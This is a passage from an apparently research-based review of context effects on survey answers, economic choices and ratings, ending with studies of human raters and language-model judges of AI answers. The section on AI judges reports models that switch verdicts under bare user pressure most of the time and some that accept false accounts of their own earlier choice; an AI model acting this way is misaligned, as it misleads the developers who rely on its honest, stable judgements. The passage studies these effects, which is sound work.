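He first used the people who had not heard political questions to work out how answers about the standard of living predict ladder ratings. He fitted an ordered probit, a model that gives each person a score based on those answers, adds a random error, and divides the resulting scale into 11 rungs at estimated cut points. The higher someone's score, the more likely they are to be on one of the upper rungs. For each person interviewed in 2008, the model turned their standard-of-living answers into a probability for every rung, and Deaton averaged the rungs using these probabilities:

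expected rating = 0 × P(rung 0) + 1 × P(rung 1) + … + 10 × P(rung 10)

The first step used standard-of-living answers from 2008, which also came after political questions and were therefore slightly too negative. To correct this in the second step, Deaton measured how much the questions had lowered people's scores during the randomised period, added that amount back to the 2008 scores, and recalculated the probabilities.

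A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the second correction is much smaller than the first. Suppose that, without political questions, people satisfied with their standard of living rate their lives at 7.3 on average, and dissatisfied people at 5.3. In 2008, after political questions, 80% say they are satisfied and the average ladder rating is 6.4. The first correction replaces the 6.4 with a prediction based on the satisfied share, 0.80 × 7.3 + 0.20 × 5.3 = 6.90. The second raises that share to 83.6%, because the political questions reduced it by 3.6 points, and this raises the prediction only to 6.97.

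Both steps rely on Deaton's findings from 2009 and 2010 also holding in 2008. They require that people's standard of living was related to their life ratings in the same way, and that the earlier political questions distorted those ratings about as much as the later ones did. Deaton tested the second assumption by looking for jumps in the ratings on days when Gallup changed its political questions. He concluded that whether people heard any political questions mattered much more than which ones they heard.

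The correction reversed his main conclusion about the recovery. Americans rated their lives higher at the end of 2010 than at the start of 2008 in the raw data, but after the correction their ratings were still below the early 2008 level.

Gallup used a similar model, adding demographic, party and regional variables, and replaced its published figures for 2008. The revision raised the year's average rating from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of people classed as "thriving", based on their ratings of their present and future lives, from 45.1% to 48.9%. The share classed as "suffering" and the average rating of future life hardly changed. Gallup considered the broad trend unaffected, since 2008 was still the worst year it had measured. This is compatible with Deaton's conclusion, because 2008 can be the worst year on average and still have begun at a level that people had not regained by the end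 of 2010.

To check the model, Gallup used it to predict the 2009 and 2010 ratings of people who had not heard political questions, then compared the predictions with their actual answers. The predictions were close, especially for monthly averages. This is reassuring, but it can't show that the model works for 2008, when there were no answers unaffected by political questions to compare.

The size of the error in 2008 is much less certain than its direction. Gallup raised the 2008 average by about 0.3 of a rung, roughly half the gap that the randomised comparison found in early 2009. The questions asked in 2008 may have lowered ratings less than those asked in 2009, or the model used for the adjustment may correct too little.

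### Who rated their lives lower

Deaton's first explanation was that Americans dislike politics and politicians so much that thinking about them makes their own lives seem worse. Only 25% of Americans approved of Congress in 2009 and 2010. Gallup also thought the questions put people in a more negative frame of mind. If a general dislike of politics were the whole explanation, even people who were happy with the country's direction should have given lower ratings.

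Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the effect of political questions on life ratings varied between groups. People asked about the direction of the United States rated their own lives lower only if they disapproved of that direction. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. The political questions also raised the ratings of the elderly relative to those of younger people.

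The results for African Americans and for the elderly are more reliable than the result for people who disapproved. Gallup randomised who heard the political questions, so researchers can compare people of the same race or age who did and didn't hear them. They can't directly do the same for people who disapproved, because the half of the sample that skipped the political questions didn't report whether they disapproved. People who dislike the direction of the country may also be less happy with their lives regardless of which questions they hear.

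Mood could still explain the gap if the question puts only people who disapprove into a bad mood and they then rate their lives by how they feel, but two findings make this doubtful as a full account. First, with a standard deviation of about 2, a gap of 0.6 rungs is about 0.3 standard deviations, while the nine mood tests by Yap and colleagues had an average effect of only about 0.15, as Lucas reports in the 2018 handbook chapter. For mood to explain the gap, a routine polling question would have to affect mood more strongly than procedures designed to change it. Second, Deaton found that Americans felt noticeably better at weekends but rated their lives about the same every day of the week.

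Schwarz and Bless's account of assimilation fits somewhat better. Someone who has just said that the country is going in the wrong direction may include the state of the country in their picture of their own life. For many African Americans in 2009, a question about Obama may have added something good to that picture. A question about personal life would then work by directing attention back to the person's own circumstances. But this account also predicts that people who approve of the country's direction will rate their lives higher after saying so, and Deaton and Stone report an effect only among those who disapproved. Lucas considers the mechanism undetermined.

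As with the Detroit questions about abortion, the effect differs between groups, so keeping the questionnaire constant is not enough to make the groups comparable. Deaton and Stone found that the political questions changed how groups ranked in well-being.

The same problem affects trends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the political questions lower the ratings of people who disapprove of the country's direction by 0.8 and don't affect anyone else's. If 75% disapprove, the national average is 0.6 too low. If a popular new government reduces that share to 60%, the average is only 0.48 too low, so well-being appears to rise by 0.12 even though nobody's life has changed and Gallup has asked the same questions. That apparent rise is more than twice the size of the direct effect of the recession's rise in unemployment.

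The half who began with the ladder are not entirely free of context either. McFadden points out that political news in the media might influence life ratings too. Randomising the questionnaire removes only the context that the pollster controls, and a person who picks up the phone after watching an angry debate may already be thinking about the country.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the problem can be fixed. Lucas says that one question about personal life eliminated the effect very easily, while Deaton and Stone call the effects large and not easily removed. They may disagree partly because one side is looking at averages and the other at groups. From August 2009, the only political question left was the one about Obama, and the two halves had indistinguishable averages. If that question still raised some people's ratings and lowered others', the average would not show it.

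### Two life ratings in one interview

Lucas, Freedman and Cornman found little sign of context effects in a different kind of study, *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments*. Participants rated their satisfaction with life at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and had also given ratings in earlier years.

The two ratings correlated at only .62, but most of the disagreement between them looks like random error. Schwarz and Strack had treated similar figures as a sign that people build their answers from whatever is on their minds. If the interview had brought irrelevant material to mind, the rating at the end should have correlated less with people's ratings from earlier years than the rating at the beginning did. Both correlated with those earlier ratings about equally, at between .40 and .50. The researchers also found that the material discussed in between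 had only small effects on the final rating.

Lucas nevertheless accepts the Gallup result as a real exception to the pattern of small effects, and Stone and colleagues published a replication in 2022. Both results can be right because the studies differ in several ways. Gallup asked its political questions at the very start of the call, immediately before the ladder. By the end of an hour, people have thought about many things, and each may affect their answer less. Gallup's data also suggest that the effect weakens later in an interview. About 80% of people were satisfied with their standard of living, which implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. A fall of 3.6 points is therefore about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for the ladder. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in subject as well as position.

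Unlike Gallup's respondents, people in the one-hour interview had also rated their lives once before. Some may have remembered their first answer and stayed close to it, which would hide some of the influence of what came in between.

Even without these differences, an effect as large as Gallup's would barely change a correlation. Suppose that a random half of the people in the one-hour interview had heard political questions just before their second rating, and that this lowered their rating by 0.6 of a rung. With a standard deviation of 2, the effect would add about 2% to the variance of the second rating and lower the correlation from .62 to about .61.

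An influence can therefore be minor for individuals and still ruin a comparison of averages. People differ by several rungs, so an error of 0.6 rarely turns a satisfied person into a miserable one. National averages move much less, and the direct effect of a severe recession on them may be under a tenth of a rung. A developer comparing two AI models of nearly equal quality is also looking for a small difference between averages, so a small bias could distort the result even if the raters' individual judgements are mostly sound.

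## Experiments on framing, irrelevant numbers and switched choices

Context changes people's choices and the prices they name, as well as their satisfaction scores, and some of the experiments that show this have replicated better than the ones on mood. Economists have usually trusted choices and prices more than scores, because someone who picks an option or names a price may have to live with the result. Comparing two AI answers has some of the same appeal, since the rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means.

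### One epidemic described in two ways

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% took the sure programme. Another 155 students read the same story but chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the sure programme, although saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die.

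Tversky and Kahneman explain this framing effect by the way people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome against a reference point, and each further life matters a little less than the one before, whether they are counting lives saved or lives lost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives a value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. When the same outcomes are deaths, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as −16.3, so the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

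Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), shrank from 1.13 to 0.60. If the two programmes were about equally popular overall, this means a gap of nearly 30 percentage points instead of 50. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and varied across samples no more than chance would produce. By comparison, the median effect in *Many Labs 2*, the later project by Klein and colleagues, fell from 0.60 to 0.15. The 2014 project also repeated the question about letting in Communist reporters, with North Korea as the other country for American respondents, and the order effect appeared again, with a d of 0.30.

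A gap between two groups doesn't show which description brings out what people really want. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems comes closer to showing a mistake. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

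### Bets that people choose and bets that they price

If people had one fixed ranking of their options, they would give the same ranking whether a researcher asked them to choose or to name a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had about the same average value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

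In one experiment, 173 students chose between a safer and a riskier bet in each of several pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in most of those cases they now put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

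Two further experiments varied the procedure. One asked for buying prices, which are usually lower than selling prices. In the other, 14 students received long individual instructions, made each choice three times, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
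|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could account for this. Let p be the chance that a student truly prefers the safer bet, r the chance of a slip when choosing, and s the chance of a slip when pricing. The two columns should then be:

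first column = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

second column = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

No value of p fits the results exactly. The closest is one half, which makes the two expressions equal however often people slip. But reversals in the first experiment were nearly fourteen times as common in one direction as in the other. The students were not indifferent either, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they stayed consistent.

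The likely cause is that the two tasks draw attention to different features of a bet. A person naming a price starts from the amount to be won, which is already in dollars, and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. Across 49 pairs of bets, raising the riskier bet's prize relative to the safer one's made people more likely to price the riskier bet higher, but had no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. Eye movements also fit this account, since people look more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when naming a price.

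In the real-money experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer with little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they said they preferred, buying that back at their lower price, and starting again. The other two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected how they felt.

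Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average, so inexperience with gambling does little to explain them. The reversals make it hard to correct a context effect by removing the context, because a researcher has to ask for a preference in some form, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously neutral.

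### Prices that follow a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

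Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits worked as an anchor, a starting value that pulls later estimates towards it. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a similar majority valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the starting level is arbitrary but people then value other items sensibly relative to it.

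Experiments with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, examined the pattern more closely. In one, 90 students listened to a sample and turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of up to $9.99. They said whether they would hear the noise again for that sum, then stated the least they would accept for hearing it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, while the rest asked for $3.55.

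Half of them priced the shortest noise first and half the longest, which had a large effect of its own.

| Order of pricing | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

In both rows, people wanted more money for more noise, but one group wanted more for five minutes than the other wanted for ten. People partly guessed the first price in each row, then adjusted up or down from it. An analyst who saw only one group would find stable, orderly preferences and have no reason to doubt the size of the prices.

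A person's consistency within one session is weak evidence that their answers are at the right level, because they may remember their first answer and keep to it. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by Frederick and Fischhoff on household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference between what people would pay for a large and a small quantity was 2.5 times as great when the same person priced both as when separate groups each priced one.

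Agreement between people can mislead in the same way. In another of the noise experiments, students bid against each other in groups of six to eight. Beforehand, everyone in a group had considered whether they would listen to the noise for the same sum, either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge. Seeing the others' bids could only reinforce the influence of the number they had all started from.

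The 90 students' social security numbers did not affect how they ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. This is encouraging for methods based on comparisons. But anchors can also shift answers that are not about money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise for one minute, or in half the cases three minutes. To avoid the drink, those asked about one minute would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise, and those asked about three minutes with 162 seconds.

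The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger than the evidence for anchored prices. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues found very large effects (d between 1.17 and 2.42), but they asked about facts such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Someone who doesn't know how high Everest is may well take a hint from a number in the question, but that is weak evidence of how firmly they know what a bottle of wine is worth to them.

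Later tests with prices found weaker effects or none. In 2012, the economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same kind of anchor and found very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary consumer goods and none on the prices they put on lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof reported in 2020 that an obviously random price had no effect on what a large sample asked for a bottle of wine, and their short meta-analysis suggested that price anchoring depends on the circumstances. The threefold gaps among 55 students in one classroom are therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The logical point about consistency doesn't depend on that size, since any influence on a first answer can carry over to later ones.

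### Defending a face that one did not choose

Researchers often ask people to explain their answers, hoping that a good reason will confirm a real preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

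People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted those who said afterwards that they had noticed. Those who didn't notice generally gave reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected. Some reasons mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Independent judges found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

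Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found a similar result with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These studies counted a switch as detected only if the person said so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an attempt to separate noticing a switch from reporting it. In it, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. They reported 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers told them about the manipulation and asked them to pick out the switched trials, the share reported at either point rose to 92%. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other trials, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared,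 even in trials where they said nothing about it.

Ten participants never mentioned a switch during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for those pictures anyway.

This experiment made the switches easier to notice than the original did, with more of them, five seconds to look at each picture and no sleight of hand. The results were also less clear with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60% of the switches at the time and could later identify only 29% of those they had not reported, for a total of 72%. Some failures to notice are probably real, but the original figure of 13% understates how much people notice.

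In 2025, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested one reason for the silence in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. Partway through a similar task with faces, a fake error message appeared on the screen, and an actor playing the experimenter came to fix it. At the next switch, 44% of the students who had watched him fumble said that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had seen him act competently and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the final switch, the groups no longer differed significantly. Each group had only about 25 students, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that people keep quiet partly because they assume that the experimenter is right.

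A fluent reason is poor evidence that people made the choice they are defending, whether they failed to notice the switch or were just being polite. This matters for anyone who uses written explanations to check raters' judgements. Researchers have since tried similar switches on people comparing AI-written text.

### When the wording is itself evidence

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because the speaker's choice of description can itself tell the listener something relevant. They therefore object to the usual view that framing effects show people are irrational, which assumes that two descriptions of the same facts ought to produce the same decision.

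Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with minced beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. But a speaker who says "75% lean" may be implying that the beef is leaner than usual, and one who says "25% fat" may be implying that it is fattier than usual. It would then be reasonable for a shopper who doesn't know what is normal for beef to rate the "75% lean" beef more highly.

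The answer options on a questionnaire can also influence what people report. In a 1985 experiment by Schwarz and others, people reported how much television they watched on a scale whose top option was either "more than two and a half hours" a day or "more than four and a half hours". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when that was the top option, apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be typical. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this with 5,899 people and found an effect of almost the same size (d = 0.49, compared with 0.50 in the original).

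The reply works less well for some of the other experiments. It partly works for the epidemic, because the sentence about saving 200 people doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader might hope a few of them would survive too. It barely works for the pair of money decisions, where the students had all the figures and most still picked the worse combination. It also doesn't explain why people would put a higher price on one fully described bet when they had just said they preferred another.

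Only some anchors can reasonably be taken as information. In an early version of the noise experiment, the researchers suggested a payment of 10 or 50 cents, which a participant could have taken as a clue to how unpleasant or risky the noise was. Ariely and colleagues switched to social security numbers to rule that out, since nobody could think that their own number contained information about a noise. Choice blindness may be partly a reasonable response to evidence. When an experimenter hands you a photograph as the one you chose, that is normally good evidence that you chose it, and Marchant and colleagues found that people trusted their own memory more when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

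Even a reasonable response can spoil a measurement. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether beef is labelled "lean" or "fat", the label contains no information about the beef, but the shopper can't know that. The same would be true if a rating page marked one of two AI answers as "suggested" at random. Raters who leaned towards the marked answer might be behaving sensibly, but their choices would reflect the mark more than the answers themselves.

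One way to tell the two kinds of context apart is to show people where the context came from. If they respond to it because they take it as evidence, the effect should fade once they know that chance produced it. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Higher numbers on the wheel still led to higher estimates.

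## Experiments on people and models that rate AI answers

People comparing two chatbot answers are reading unfamiliar text, often on a subject they know little about, and usually for pay. Their judgments might be easier to distort than a choice between two faces. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the switched-choice procedure on people doing this kind of work.

### Raters who defended the answer they had rejected

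Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each person read 20 conversations from a public set of preference data released by the AI company Anthropic and picked the better of two responses to each. After half of these choices, the next page showed one response under a heading identifying it as their choice, and they had to explain in writing why they chose it. On four of these ten pages, it was actually the response they had rejected. The pages had no "A" or "B" label and no longer showed the other response.

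Raters objected on 18 of the 200 switched trials, so 91% of the switches passed without comment. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 never objected. Nine of those 39 described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, so, as with the photographs, people noticed more than they reported at the time.

One rater chose a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star and mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

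Wu had language models sort the written reasons by which response they drew on, then checked the results by hand. In 21% of the switched trials, the reason matched the response on the page, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, it matched the response the rater had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Of the reasons that Wu could trace to one response, about six in ten matched the original choice. These raters apparently remembered something they had liked about that response and didn't notice that the text on the page was different. This suggests that they read carelessly, but also that their choice reflected a real preference.

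The experiment doesn't show Wu's stronger conclusion, that raters who miss a switch, or notice it and keep quiet, feed a corrupted signal into training. Raters chose with both responses in view, before the switch, and developers would normally train on that choice. Raters' reactions to the switch on the next page don't show that the choice was wrong. The results do show that raters have a poor grasp of their reasons for choosing, which is a problem for a developer who trains a model on written explanations or asks raters to confirm a choice from memory. Wu also cites evidence that switching people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, but ordinary rating software doesn't switch answers, and professional platforms often keep both on the screen.

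The choices themselves may also have been unreliable. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the pairs may have been closely matched, since Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the original raters only about 63% of the time.

### The same responses rated singly and in pairs

A more direct way to test a choice is to ask for it again in another form. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 33 students in a graduate computer science course and 720 conversations from the same Anthropic data. In one task, the students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared two responses and either picked the better one or said they had no preference. Everyone did both tasks on the same material, at different times and with the items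 reshuffled.

To compare the two tasks, Dsouza and Kovatchev counted the higher-rated response as the preferred one. People's verdicts matched in 60% of cases. In 28%, they had a preference in one task and a tie in the other, and in 12% they preferred a different response in each task.

By comparison, two people doing the same task agreed in 54% of cases when they rated responses one at a time and 59% when they compared responses. By this measure, changing the task affected the verdict about as much as changing the person. Changing the person mattered somewhat more when agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and treats a reversal as worse than a tie (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Weighted kappa was .50 for the same person across the two tasks and about .40 for two people on the same task.

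No group did the same task twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. Some of the mismatches also come from the scale, because someone who slightly prefers one response may still give both a 4.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters agreed about as much on ratings as on comparisons, although developers commonly assume that comparisons are more reliable. They also found that the items on which two raters strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two tasks, and concluded that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. But with only two raters per item, some strong disagreements will be due to chance and wouldn't recur in any format.

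The range of the scale may also matter. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored model responses from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week apart. Their scores agreed best with AI judges' scores on the 0-to-5 scale.

### Layouts, sequences and a conversation beforehand

The largest randomised experiments on rating conditions have used social media posts. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. Every layout used the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

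| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

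Raters with the fourth layout found a quarter more hate speech than those with the first. Raters who went through the whole batch twice also used a label less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired by then. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, order changed the share of hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points. An earlier experiment by Beck and others in 2022 found a difference of about 7 points in the same direction, so the size of the effect is evidently hard to predict.

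None of the five layouts is obviously a neutral baseline. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use it, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Ratings may also depend on the preceding items. One annotator scoring Estonian texts for subjectivity noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower scores than they otherwise might have. This looks like a contrast effect, in which the annotator judged each text against the recent ones. It is only one person's impression, but *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and offensive language. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which keeps such effects from favouring any one text but adds to the disagreement between annotators.

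In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 participants to rate how harmful short posts about immigration, religion or gender were, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). To change what people had in mind before rating, the researchers had 60 participants first read about a public dispute on the same theme and discuss their own experience with an AI interviewer. The interviewer turned the conversation into a short first-person account that participants could reread while rating. The other 44 went straight to the posts.

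The average harm rating was 3.12 after the conversation and 2.78 without it. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% after the conversation and 9.5% without it. People also agreed with each other less after the conversation. Munir and colleagues deliberately wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, so they regard the effect as an upper limit for ordinary material.

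The researchers don't regard the change as a distortion. They think people's experience is relevant to whether a post is harmful, and that a rushed labelling task leaves it unused. They acknowledge that participants may instead have guessed that higher ratings were wanted, but consider the lower agreement evidence against this, since people who are all trying to please should converge. However, agreement would also fall if some participants raised their ratings to please the researchers and others ignored the hint.

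As with the question about Communist reporters, a developer who collected harm ratings both ways would have no neutral way to decide which set to train on.

These tasks closely resemble judging whether an AI answer is harmful, but not judging whether it is factually correct. Few experiments have randomly varied the order of items or the neighbouring questions for people rating chatbot answers, so the size of these effects in RLHF data must largely be inferred.

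### AI judges under contradiction and pressure

Developers increasingly use language models to rate AI answers because the models are cheaper and faster than people. They don't get tired or irritated, but anything in the prompt can affect their ratings.

Wu gave 15 models a version of the switched-choice test. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. In one condition, Wu then calmly referred to the rejected response as the one the model had preferred and asked the model to elaborate. In another, he described the choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider.

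Nine of the models almost never went along with the false account of their choice (1.5% of trials or fewer). The other six did so in between 4.1% and 33.0% of trials. Under explicit pressure, however, the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. (This covers 13 models, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the first two.)

The models' original answer was still in the prompt, whereas Wu's human raters couldn't look up what they had written a minute earlier. The models' success in catching the false account therefore doesn't show that they are more self-aware than people. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, with no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 51.7% of trials instead of 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still caught nearly every case.

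Giving in to pressure might be partly reasonable, because a judge that stands in for human raters is supposed to predict what people prefer, and a user's opinion is some evidence of that. But Wu offered only an opinion, without an argument, and a judge that abandons nine in ten verdicts on that basis adds little to what the user has already said. In ordinary use, nobody challenges the judge's verdicts, so the finding matters mainly when the prompt reveals which answer somebody favours.

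### Which answer comes first

AI judges can show order effects without any such intervention. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models compare the same two business plans 20 times in each order. All three models' judgments depended on the order to some degree. Because the test used only one pair of plans, it shows that the effect can occur but provides little evidence of how common it is.

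Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested 439 pairs of answers and included the baseline that Dsouza and Kovatchev's study lacked. They sent every prompt twice unchanged to measure how often a judge contradicts itself, then subtracted that rate from the rate at which it changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. If a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 after a swap and 4 in 100 after a repetition, the order effect is 6 in 100.

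The order effect was at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two older models, it was 37 and 21 in 100. Typed decision models are a newer and much cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight of them showed a clear order effect, of up to 24 in 100.

The effects are much larger when the two answers are nearly equal. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of the same news articles. The summaries were cut to about the same length, and the models could not call a tie. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

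In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Random guessing would produce a reversal rate close to the 53% observed, but it would favour the two positions equally. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever came second. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't find a difference in quality.

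This explanation fits the small effects in the newest models, because Lukassen and colleagues used pairs with one answer already marked as better. The two studies also tested different models, however, so the closeness of the pairs may not account for the whole difference. Among the typed decision models, which state their confidence, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. (This leaves out two tests, in which an emotional tone or an invented citation on the better answer often reversed even confident verdicts.)

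*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that verdicts that changed with the order of the answers matched the reference on only 47% to 51% of pairs. A figure of about 50% is expected however good the judge is, because when a judge picks a different answer in each order, exactly one of the two verdicts must be right. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders matched the reference on just 60% to 69% of pairs, so consistency across orders is a weak guarantee of accuracy.

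The measured effect of order also depends on how researchers read the judge's verdict. A common shortcut is to look only at which option the judge is most likely to name in its first word, instead of reading its written answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. With the shortcut, 89.7% of verdicts on these pairs reversed when the order was swapped, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. Some published order effects may therefore be too large.

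### Neighbouring questions and earlier scores

AI judges often score several qualities of a text at once, much as people answer several survey questions in a row. Camuffo and colleagues had four models score one business venture on ten criteria, from 0 to 100, either in ten separate prompts or all together. Eight of GPT-5's ten scores differed significantly between the two methods, by up to about 10 points. Rearranging the criteria within the joint prompt changed five of its scores, by smaller amounts. The older GPT-4o was more sensitive, and rearranging the criteria changed all ten of its scores. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times, but always with the same text, so these shifts may not be typical.

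In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, from its general sentiment to whether it called for genocide, and then answer them again in reverse order. Reversing the order had a significant effect only on the four least capable models. It affected GPT-OSS 120B most, nearly halving the odds that the model chose a more hateful category over the one below it. The effect was not significant for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

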